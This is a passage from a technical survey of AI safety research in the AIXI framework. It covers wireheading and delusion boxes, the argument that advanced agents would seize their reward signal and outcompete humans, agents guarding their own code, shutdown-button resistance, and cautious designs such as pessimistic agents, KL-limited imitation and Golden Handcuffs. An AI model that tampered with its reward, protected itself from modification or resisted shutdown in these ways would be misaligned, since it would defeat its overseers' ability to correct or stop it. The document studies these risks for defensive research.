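Ring and Orseau present most of this as informal arguments rather than theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment. They go too far in concluding that this agent may be the best suited for general intelligence in the real world. It does not deceive itself, but nothing in its utility makes it do what anyone asks, and it could learn as much from experimenting on people as on levers. The definition also works only for deterministic hypotheses. If some hypotheses are random, every coin flip reduces $\rho(h)$ even though the agent learns nothing from it, so the agent could keep watching coin flips indefinitely. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter later avoided this by basing the utility on how much the agent expects its weights to change, much as BayesExp does when it explores.

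Ring and Orseau then let the world read and overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent can already get full reward from its delusion box, so it only needs to keep its code safe. In a simple case, its code can change only into that of a "simpleton" that sets the box to report 0. The agent then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact, so its utility is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has to give up correct predictions to get the information it needs about dangers. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival alone is not enough for it, because an intact agent may still learn nothing new.

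### Why an agent would intervene in its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne ask whether an agent that isn't given a delusion box would find a similar device for itself. They imagine a magic box whose screen shows how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, and the agent's reward is the number that a computer reads from the picture. Because the box already provides a correct measure of the world, the designers only have to tell the agent the result.

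Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the distal hypothesis, $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, the reward is the number on the screen. Under the proximal hypothesis, $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, it is the number the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The argument needs six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
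2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap, whichever is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

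Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle, the agent has 1,000 cycles left, and it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 1 percent. By holding up the card for one cycle, the agent gives up at most 0.6. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent learns how to gain an extra 0.4 in every later cycle, so the expected gain from the test is about $0.01\times0.4\times1000=4$. The agent runs the test, receives a reward of 1, and discards the distal hypothesis.

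After that, only losing control of the camera can lower the agent's reward. People might take the card away, so the agent has a reason to stop them. More energy and better defences can always make the loss of control slightly less likely. According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources and leave them no energy to grow food.

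The argument depends on the agent and its setting. An agent that has only seen chess positions may find "reward comes from winning" far simpler than a description of the Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess, and may never take the proximal hypothesis seriously. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little to gain from the test. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room might rule out some interventions. Pessimistic agents, which act on the worst of their plausible hypotheses, may decline to run the test at all. AIXI with a dogmatic prior could also fail to run it. We cannot predict from the argument alone what trained systems will do, although in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents did relieve a simulated need directly and leave their tasks unsolved.

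### Reward as a signal

A reader of the announcement of AIXI Labs, a new organisation that studies AI safety through variants of AIXI, raised a different objection. Designers use reward as a signal to produce some behaviour. Maximising it is a good stand-in for that behaviour only if the agent is too weak to cheat, as with programs that play computer games. AIXI solves a problem in which the reward never had to communicate anything, so it is unsurprising that no schedule of rewards communicates what people want. On this view, the right problem is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is and the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

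Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the same ambiguity arises in assistance games. The machine observes the person through physical sensors, so it can hypothesize that the payoff depends on what the sensors record. The reader replies that people also know their eyes and ears are physical and still learn what others want. The reader also finds it strange to combine an ideally powerful learner with the crudest possible signals from the person. It seems equally strange to the reader to rank hypotheses about the payoff by analogy with AIXI, which does not solve assistance games.

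The 2022 argument barely applies to a machine that solves an assistance game well, but it is unclear how to build one. A machine with a universal prior lacks the strong assumptions people begin with about how behaviour reveals wishes, so a designer would have to supply them. The wrong assumptions could lead the machine to optimize what the microphone records instead of what the person wants.

### Utility functions over histories

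If AIXI judged its own future, instead of waiting for a number from outside, there would be no signal to seize. In the general form that Wyeth and Hutter give in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a utility function $u$ assigns a number to each entire history of actions and percepts, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[u]$$

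Discounted reward is one such function, and Ring and Orseau's four agents have others. Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle $t$ gives $1-1/t$ with no discounting. The agent should press it at some point, but waiting one more cycle is always better.

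According to Demski and Garrabrant, a powerful reward learner works against each attempt to stop it from wireheading, but an agent that evaluates predicted observations with its present utility function has no incentive to wirehead. If a robot's utility is the number of sorted parcels it sees, it gains nothing by rewriting its parcel counter, because its present function would not count parcels that exist only in the counter.

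But Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a fixed utility function, and it still uses the delusion box. The parcel robot gains nothing by changing how it counts, but it can hang a photograph of sorted parcels in front of its camera. Since $u$ may depend on actions as well as percepts, the designers could assign zero utility to any history in which the robot hangs up a photograph, but they would then have to anticipate every other trick.

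### Learning what people value

Designers who cannot write down the right utility function could let the agent learn it. Daniel Dewey proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). A value learner starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a rule $P(U\mid h')$ that specifies how strongly a complete history $h'$ supports each candidate $U$. After history $h$ it chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h\,a)\sum_U P(U\mid h')\,U(h')$$

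The outer sum averages over the complete histories that might follow, and the inner sum scores each history with the candidate utility functions, weighted by how strongly that history supports them. A value learner can in principle learn any utility function if its designers can define what counts as evidence for it.

That definition is the hard part. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. Suppose a value learner is 99 percent sure that its owner wants a beautiful garden, but it can satisfy that wish only to degree 0.3, whereas it could completely satisfy a wish for the drug. If it gives the owner the drug, the owner will ask for nothing else, and a naive evidence rule will then assign the drug wish a probability of, say, 0.95. The learner therefore values drugging the owner at 0.95 and gardening at about 0.30. A better rule would treat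 requests made under the drug as evidence about the drug, but the designers would need to foresee this and every similar case.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function. They also allow the agent to take an action only if, roughly, the rewards it expects to receive agree with those its candidate utility functions imply. An agent that held a card in front of the camera would be certain of receiving a reward of 1. If its candidate utility functions implied only a 10 percent chance that the resulting state deserved a 1, the rule would forbid the action. The designers don't have to list forbidden tricks, but the agent must have accurate beliefs about which rewards it will receive and which rewards the resulting states deserve.

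### Caring about the world behind the percepts

Most people would not want a machine that made them falsely believe their families were safe, because they care about their families rather than their own evidence. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies this idea to agents that learn a model of their environment, by defining the utility function over variables in the model rather than over observations. If the model contains both the screen and the camera, and the utility is the number on the screen, the agent gains nothing by covering the camera.

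The agent then needs an accurate model, but Hibbard does not think this counts against the proposal, because an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

Identifying the variable that represents the screen is harder. A designer who writes the model by hand can label that variable, but AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and one may simulate atoms while another stores only a table of likely pictures. Hibbard accepts that the definition of the utility function has to assume something about the environment. AIXI's designers would need a rule that finds the screen in every program that represents one.

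Percepts also cannot settle every question the agent would care about. Suppose two programs produce identical percepts, but in one a person is suffering behind a door that never opens. Hutter's mixture treats them as a single environment. If it kept them apart, their relative weights would never change, so the prior would permanently determine how much the agent worried about that person. This need not be irrational, since people care about things they will never see, but it makes the agent depend on the prior in another way that evidence cannot correct.

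### Missing probability as death

A utility function over histories also has to cover histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses fall silent after a while, and this causes the semimeasure loss in its mixture. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After history $h$ and action $a$, this chance is

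$$L_\nu(h\,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h\,a)$$

An agent that receives no percept takes no further action, which seems a reasonable definition of death for something that consists only of a policy.

They proved that a value-maximising agent treats this kind of death as equivalent to a permanent state with reward 0. This is because the missing probability can be assigned to an added "dead" percept that, once it occurs, repeats forever with reward 0. The probabilities then add to 1, and every policy's value stays the same because the zeros add nothing. AIXI therefore values death at 0, even though its definition doesn't mention death.

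With rewards from 0 to 1, death is as bad as the worst possible life. With rewards from −1 to 0, it is as good as the best. An environment from Wyeth and Hutter makes the reversal easy to calculate. In each cycle the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1, or a perilous one for a reward of 2 that has a 50 percent chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always acting safely is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth

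$$2\times\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23$$

Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the safe policy's value to −2 but the perilous policy's only to −1/3, because a dead agent receives no more negative rewards. If the agent could not die, the subtraction would lower every policy's value by 3 and change no decision. Martin and colleagues proved that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available.

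They suggest that negative rewards could work as a tripwire. The agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, and the designers would not have to specify what "too capable" means. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous and needs a safe way to die. The tripwire would also fail for a wireheading agent if 0 is among the possible rewards, because the agent could seize its signal and set every reward to 0, which is worth as much as death.

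AIXI is also bad at learning how dangerous its environment is. Suppose each cycle carries a 10 percent risk of death, and the agent initially gives equal weight to the true environment and to a safe version with the same percepts. Each cycle it survives multiplies the relative weight of the true environment by 0.9, so after 20 cycles the agent is 89 percent sure that it is safe. This inference is reasonable, just as surviving many rounds of Russian roulette is evidence that the gun is empty, but only the agent's death could correct it. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimated risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true risk. The estimate need not fall for actions it never takes, so AIXI may continue to avoid dangers such as cliffs.

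### Missing probability as ignorance

A hypothesis may also stop yielding predictions because it is a poor predictor, which is no reason to expect the world to end. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. They propose interpreting this loss as total ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure $\nu$ then represents a credal set, like those in infra-Bayesianism, containing every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does.

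They calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

The integral adds up the probability that the utility is at least $b$, over all levels $b$. For ordinary probabilities this gives the usual expected value.

Suppose an action leads to a utility of 0.4 with probability 0.3 and to a utility of 1 with probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. If the missing part is death and death is worth 0, the action is worth

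$$0.3\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.62$$

If these are the only possible utilities, the utility is certain to be at least 0.4, wherever the missing probability goes, so the levels up to 0.4 contribute 0.4. Only the second outcome has a utility above 0.4, so the levels between 0.4 and 1 add $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. The Choquet integral is 0.70, the same as if the missing 0.2 went to the worst listed outcome. Solomonoff's normalisation would give $0.62/0.8=0.775$. An agent offered a certain utility of 0.65 instead would accept it if it treated the missing probability as death, but refuse it if it used the Choquet integral or normalisation.

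In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows the same worst-case rule as an infra-Bayesian agent. If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the worst way for a history to continue is an endless run of zeros, so the integral gives the same value as the death interpretation. AIXI's usual value function is thus a special case.

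The perilous environment has no reward of 0, so the two readings give different values there. The worst continuation after a silence is now a reward of 1 in every cycle. This makes the perilous policy worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe one. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers both values by 3 and doesn't change this preference, so the agent's attitude to risk no longer depends on where the reward scale starts. It does depend on which rewards the designers list as possible, since adding a reward of 0 that never occurs would lower the perilous policy's value back to 2/3.

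Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a program can approximate the integral's value for a policy from below if the utility is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the semimeasure over histories is also lower semicomputable. If the environment is lower semicomputable, the same is true of the best value any policy can achieve. Under the death interpretation, negative rewards can make this approximation impossible. The result helps only modestly, because near-optimal agents need only limit-computable values, and the property is often lost anyway when the agent updates on a history. An agent can partly avoid this second problem by maximising the integral over only the histories that begin with what it has seen, without dividing by their probability.

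The Choquet integral always assigns the value of the worst continuation to any history that stops. It therefore cannot represent an agent that regards death as worse than anything that could have followed, as in the calculation that gave 0.62, or one that prefers an early end to years of negative reward. Both preferences can be written as legitimate utility functions over finite and infinite histories. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some principled way of redistributing the missing probability would be better.

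## Can a universal agent be made provably cautious?

Besides changing AIXI's goal, another way to stop it from seizing its reward signal is to keep the reward but make the agent reluctant to try anything new. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have worked on variants of this kind. Cohen has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, according to Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026). These variants give up some reward in exchange for a safety theorem. Most of them rely on a mentor, a trusted person or program that can choose actions for the agent. The mentor also does the exploring, which could otherwise destroy the agent.

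### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that ranks its world-models by their current weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

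Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the pessimistic agent has kept. Suppose three models have weights of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. A familiar action is worth 0.6 under all of them, and a new action is worth 1, 0.9 and 0, respectively. The new action has an expected value of about 0.93, so AIXI takes it. The pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ also takes it, because the top two models cover 0.96 of the weight and the new action is worth at least 0.9 under both. With $\beta=0.97$, the agent must also consider the third model, under which the new action is worth 0, so it stays with the familiar action.

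Such an agent hardly explores, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, as in Thompson sampling, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They have no bound on how long either takes.

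The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event $E$ is any set of histories that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is smaller for events that are harder to describe. The mentor may still cause $E$.

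The proof uses the same kind of punishing environment as the dogmatic prior. This environment matches the true one until $E$ happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever, so its weight relative to the true environment stays at $c_E$ until $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps the punishing environment in its set, and any plan that begins by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. The same argument applies to every sufficiently simple new event, so the designers don't have to list the dangerous ones.

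The required pessimism is severe. Suppose a check for $E$ adds ten bits to the true environment's program, so that $c_E$ is about 1/1000, and the true environment has a weight of 1/2. To keep the risk below 1 percent, the agent must consider environments that hold all but about 1/200,000 of its total weight. A universal prior would give our world far less weight than 1/2. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting weights as the new prior. The theorems also require the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and true rewards to stay above some positive minimum.

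The safety theorem limits the agent's chance of taking the last step that completes an event, but the agent can still bring about the situation in which that step matters. In one of their examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. For any $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so a statistician who watches its actions will eventually be 99 percent sure that they don't come from a fair coin. With the mentor alone, this event would probably never happen. If $\beta$ is close to 1, the agent is unlikely to take the action that completes the event, so the mentor's coin flip usually completes it.

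### An agent with no use for the outside world

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) limit what an agent could gain from power. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also enters its rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent receives a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, according to its single most probable world-model. By the time its actions can affect anything outside the room, the episode's rewards are final, so it has no reason to seek power there.

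A mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor. The probability that the mentor chooses tends to zero, and the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor.

The agent could still learn a dangerous model. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and persuade the operator to leave the room and then have someone change that number. The prior therefore penalises models that use a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. As the penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models tends to 1.

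This theorem assumes that accurate but dangerous models need more memory than the true one, because they have to simulate the outside world during the episode. Cohen and colleagues do not prove this assumption, and their only evidence is that successful reinforcement learners used more memory in larger environments. The theorem also holds only eventually, so it does not cover the agent's early behavior. The agent can only do tasks that fit inside a room, and its solutions have to convince the operator but need not be correct.

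### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a simpler form of caution. They first train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while limiting how far it departs from the imitator. They usually measure this departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence an observer would gain that the trained agent is acting rather than the imitator. A total limit of 10 bits allows the agent to switch to a behaviour that the imitator would produce with a probability of about 1/1000.

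If the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted person, any finite budget would rule out everything that person never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that a Bayesian imitator with Solomonoff's prior gives much weaker protection. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, and let $\pi^*$ be a policy that earns close to the maximum reward. For every hypothesis about how people act, another agrees with it until $E$ happens and then switches to $\pi^*$. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must still give the switch a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ when $E$ happens, because no earlier data could count against it. The agent can therefore follow $\pi^*$ from then on at a total cost, in bits, of

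$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\le K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d$$

The terms on the right are the lengths of programs for the utility function $U$, the event $E$, and the product of a target value $v$ and the imitator's probability for the history $h$, plus a small constant $d$. The product could take many bits to describe, but sometimes a slightly different target shortens the description. If the total is 30 bits, a 30-bit budget lets the agent earn nearly the maximum for the rest of its life, however long that is.

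More training data helps very little. It can help only by raising the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of about 29 bits for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it early on to stop talking. After that, the model predicted further silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. Another language model preferred the original teacher to this agent in 89 percent of comparisons. With half the budget, the agent still fell silent much of the time.

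The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily exploit simple behaviour that its imitator has not ruled out. It does not test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), in which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the demonstrator. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator uses 0.4 and 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A KL budget relative to this imitator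 is therefore at least as strict as the same budget relative to the demonstrator.

The probability that this imitator asks for help tends to zero, but nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. One might approximate it by training several networks and using the lowest of their probabilities. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses.

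The problem arises from adding an optimiser, and pure imitation may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

### Golden Handcuffs

A Bayesian imitator gives weak protection because it never rules out that everything will change after a simple new event. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make use of the same open-mindedness. Their agent is a version of AIXI whose prior allows much worse rewards than it will ever receive. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards possible down to

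$$-L=1-\frac1\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. This is equivalent to squeezing the true rewards into the range from $1-\delta$ to 1 while the agent believes they could fall to 0. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, the agent has little to gain from a change and a lot to lose, which explains the name.

With $\delta=0.01$, the minimum is −99. Suppose a new plan leads to −99 forever with probability $p$ and otherwise to the maximum reward of 1. It is worth

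$$-99p+(1-p)=1-100p$$

If $p$ is above 1 percent, the plan is worth less than 0, the worst reward that can really occur. If a familiar plan reliably brings 0.8, the agent rejects the new one when $p$ is above 0.2 percent. Ordinary expected value produces this caution without a separate worst-case rule.

The agent hands control to one or more mentors under two rules. If the best value it expects is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. In the example, this happens when every plan has at least a 2 percent chance of leading to −99. At step $t$, the agent also hands control, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, to a randomly chosen mentor for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At all other times it acts like AIXI. With $\gamma=0.9$, these random periods take up about 19 percent of the agent's time around step one million and 3 percent around step one billion.

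The **capability theorem** assumes that the true environment is in the agent's mixture and never gives a negative reward. It bounds the number of steps, among the first $T$, at which the agent's true value is at least $\varepsilon$ below that of the best mentor, excluding mentors with a negligible chance of selection. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the expected number of such steps grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, which Ebtekar and Cohen describe as sublinear regret. The comparison is with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation, so it does not count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

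This guarantee includes a rate, which the 2020 agent's did not, but the constants are large. For $\delta=0.01$, a single mentor and a true environment of 100 bits, the explicit bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is worse than the trivial bound for about the first $2\times10^{19}$ steps. The agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

**The safety theorem.** Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can check whether an event $E$ has just happened. If

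$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does.

The proof measures how new a moment is by its stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly at that moment. If $E$ is simple, a short program can halt when $E$ first happens. The universal prior also contains hypotheses that run such a program alongside an ordinary model of the world and give −L forever once it halts. These hypotheses make the same predictions as the ordinary model until $E$ happens, so immediately afterwards they still have a share $p$ of the weight, and the best available value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. If $L$ is large enough, this bound is −1 or lower. An action that would complete $E$ is then worth at most −1, and the optimising policy is in control only when a better action is available.

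The protection lasts for a while after a mentor has caused the event. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required size, the optimising policy can't be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences.

Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one holds with certainty and does not weaken in complex environments. Its proof does not assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If the true environment is missing, the agent is no longer guaranteed to perform well and rarely need its mentors, but it still won't be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event.

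The difficulty is that $L$ must be large. Under the same theory, the expected number of steps at which low expected value causes the agent to call in a mentor is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$, where $w_\mu$ is the true environment's prior weight. The table uses $\gamma=0.9$ and a true environment of 100 bits.

| $\delta$ | Lowest imagined reward | Largest $K(E)+C$ covered | Limit on safety deferrals |
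|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −99 | 6 bits | 69,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | about $-10^{6}$ | 19 bits | 690 million |
| $10^{-15}$ | about $-10^{15}$ | 49 bits | $7\times10^{17}$ |

With $\delta=0.01$, the theorem covers practically nothing, because 6 bits are too few to describe any event of interest. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$, and the capability bound grows roughly with the square of $L$. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that only experiments can show whether some setting is both safe and useful.

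### What the mentors have to do

A mentor must know a safe action whenever it takes over, though it does not need to recognise every catastrophe. The safety theorem does not rule out events that a mentor causes, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor takes over in situations created by other policies. As in the coin example, a person who would never cause a disaster alone might complete one that the agent has almost brought about.

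The agent also can't distinguish good new events from bad ones. If curing a disease is a simple event that no mentor has ever brought about, the theorem implies that the agent won't do it first. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe.

Another risk is that the agent builds a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then be unable to stop the successor even after taking control of the original agent. Building the first such successor might count as a simple new event, but only if $L$ is large enough to cover its description.

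The agent also plans as if it will never hand over control. Older proposals for shutdown buttons similarly have the agent reason as if nobody will press the button. Such an agent may find that pressing the button lowers its reward and look for ways to stop people from pressing it. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the trigger is inside the agent, but they have not proved this.

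### From theorems to trained systems

Wyeth argues in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026) that the central problem of AI alignment is making reinforcement learning robust. The relationship we want between a machine and a particular person is too complex to write down, so the machine has to learn it through interaction. But a learner competent enough to do this is also competent enough to interfere with its own correction. Developers normally fix a flawed system by observing its mistakes and retraining it, and a superintelligent system could stop them.

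Pessimistic agents address part of this problem by leaving unfamiliar decisions to people while people can still make them, but they do not learn to care about anyone. Wyeth considers such designs worthwhile but thinks more should be possible, since people grow up to be kind without deferring to others all their lives.

In July 2026, AIXI Labs announced that it would try to adapt Cohen's cautious designs to agents built on language models. It expects this to require new machine learning science, and considers success plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment is easy. The work is at an early stage. In a job notice, AIXI Labs lists a core team of three (Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar) and seeks someone to build its experimental research "essentially from scratch".

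One obstacle is that a trained system may not be trying to maximise reward at all. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* raises this question about every attempt to apply AIXI's safety designs in practice. Golden Handcuffs work only if the agent cares about a possible reward of −99. A system that has merely picked up habits that earned reward in training might not respond to that possibility.

Even a true reward maximiser would have to predict a loss it has never experienced. The universal prior does this automatically, because hypotheses that predict punishment keep their weight until the new event happens. A neural network trained on histories without negative rewards could learn that they never occur, and the handcuffs would then have no effect. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that networks resemble Solomonoff's predictor closely enough to avoid this. The Mixtral experiment offers some support, since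 the network did not rule out simple changes in behaviour. But networks are also known to fail when conditions differ from those in training, which is when a cautious agent needs to recognise that it should ask for help.

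## Is AIXI the right model to build on?

Most agents proposed in reply to AIXI's critics keep most of Hutter's definition and change one part, such as the hypotheses, the goal or the rule for exploring. Researchers disagree about whether such changes can together produce a theory of agents that are part of their world, and about whether companies' AI systems are becoming more like AIXI.

### Problems different in kind

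MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, by Demski and Garrabrant, argues that AIXI's size not only makes it impractical but also hides the problems that an embedded agent has to solve. The paper accepts in general that a model can be impractical because nobody needs to run it, as theorists often point out. AIXI succeeds by Bayesian updating on hypotheses that include the true world, so it can teach us about agents that do roughly the same thing, but embedded agents also face problems that the paper calls "different in kind".

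Suppose an agent knows the exact laws of physics and the starting state of its universe, but can work out only a few of the consequences. Informally, it has the right hypothesis, but Bayes' rule requires the probability that the hypothesis gives to each observation. If the agent can't calculate this probability, it doesn't know how much to raise or lower its confidence in the hypothesis. It could start with a prior over mathematical statements and update on each theorem it proves, but its beliefs would then swing back and forth without settling. Logical induction avoids this by abandoning Bayesian updating.

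Another such problem concerns what an agent's goals refer to. People value things like homes and friends, which appear only in high-level descriptions of the world. An agent that replaces its model with a more accurate one may find that the things it valued are missing from the new model. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis. AIXI never has one because it receives its reward as a number.

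The objection is less convincing when applied to prediction. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, AIXI's mixture can predict well even if the world isn't computable. If a computable predictor has a prior weight of 1/1000, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most about 10 bits, regardless of the sequence's length or source. Without realizability, however, AIXI has no guarantee about its actions or about its beliefs about causes and hidden quantities.

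Changes to AIXI can also achieve more than the objection implies. MIRI treats self-reference as a major obstacle for embedded agents, yet reflective AIXI overcomes much of it and is still recognisably AIXI. No variant has made comparable progress on limited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

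### Would an ideal agent believe that it is ideal?

One critic doubts that an ideal embedded agent can be defined by maximisation. An embedded agent should be able to reason about where it came from. Suppose it is, by definition, the highest-scoring program of at most 1,000 bits, as in Orseau and Ring's framework. There are about $10^{301}$ such programs, and no process in our universe could score them all. The agent should therefore conclude that a less exhaustive process produced it, and that it is almost certainly not the highest-scoring program. But if it is, sound reasoning has led it to a false conclusion.

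Defenders rightly reply that AIXI's theory allows environments with unlimited resources, where such a search could take place, but this doesn't help with an agent in our universe. A better reply separates the ideal agent from the machine that approximates it, much as we separate arithmetic from a pocket calculator. The machine can then correctly believe that it only approximates the ideal agent.

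The argument does not show that the definition is ill-posed. A finite set of programs has a highest score whether or not anyone looks for it, just as 97 is the largest prime below 100 even if someone guesses it. If the false belief lowered the agent's score, some program without that belief might score higher, and the definition would then select that program.

The argument does give a reason to study agents that are good enough and that a realistic process could produce. John Wentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems" about what such processes favour, but has mostly abandoned the project.

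### The case for starting from AIXI

Wyeth argues that any Bayesian superintelligence must pursue some utility function using a rich prior, and so must share AIXI's basic structure. On this view, AIXI is the simplest member of a family of models, and researchers should understand it before they replace it. Wyeth compares AIXI to the Riemann integral, which mathematicians still learn before the more general Lebesgue integral. The comparison holds only if the better theory will generalise AIXI, which MIRI doubts.

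Wyeth also complains that researchers dismiss AIXI by linking to informal arguments that nobody has proved. The results so far support this complaint only in part. Hardened AIXI, which recalculates its own past choices, weakens the case that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer. But other theorems confirmed the critics' suspicions, and some disproved what AIXI's supporters had hoped, including Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's average performance would approach the best possible.

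*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* also argues from which parts of a system a safety researcher can expect to see and change, and compares several research programmes on that basis. Work on assistance games treats the person and the machine as basic units, so it tends to skip the question of what a person is to a machine that sees only a terminal. Singular learning theory, which studies how the fine structure of a network changes during training, may be too detailed to show which behaviour to aim for. AIXI theory assumes an explicit reward, a predictive model that is nearly a black box, and a planner that uses the model.

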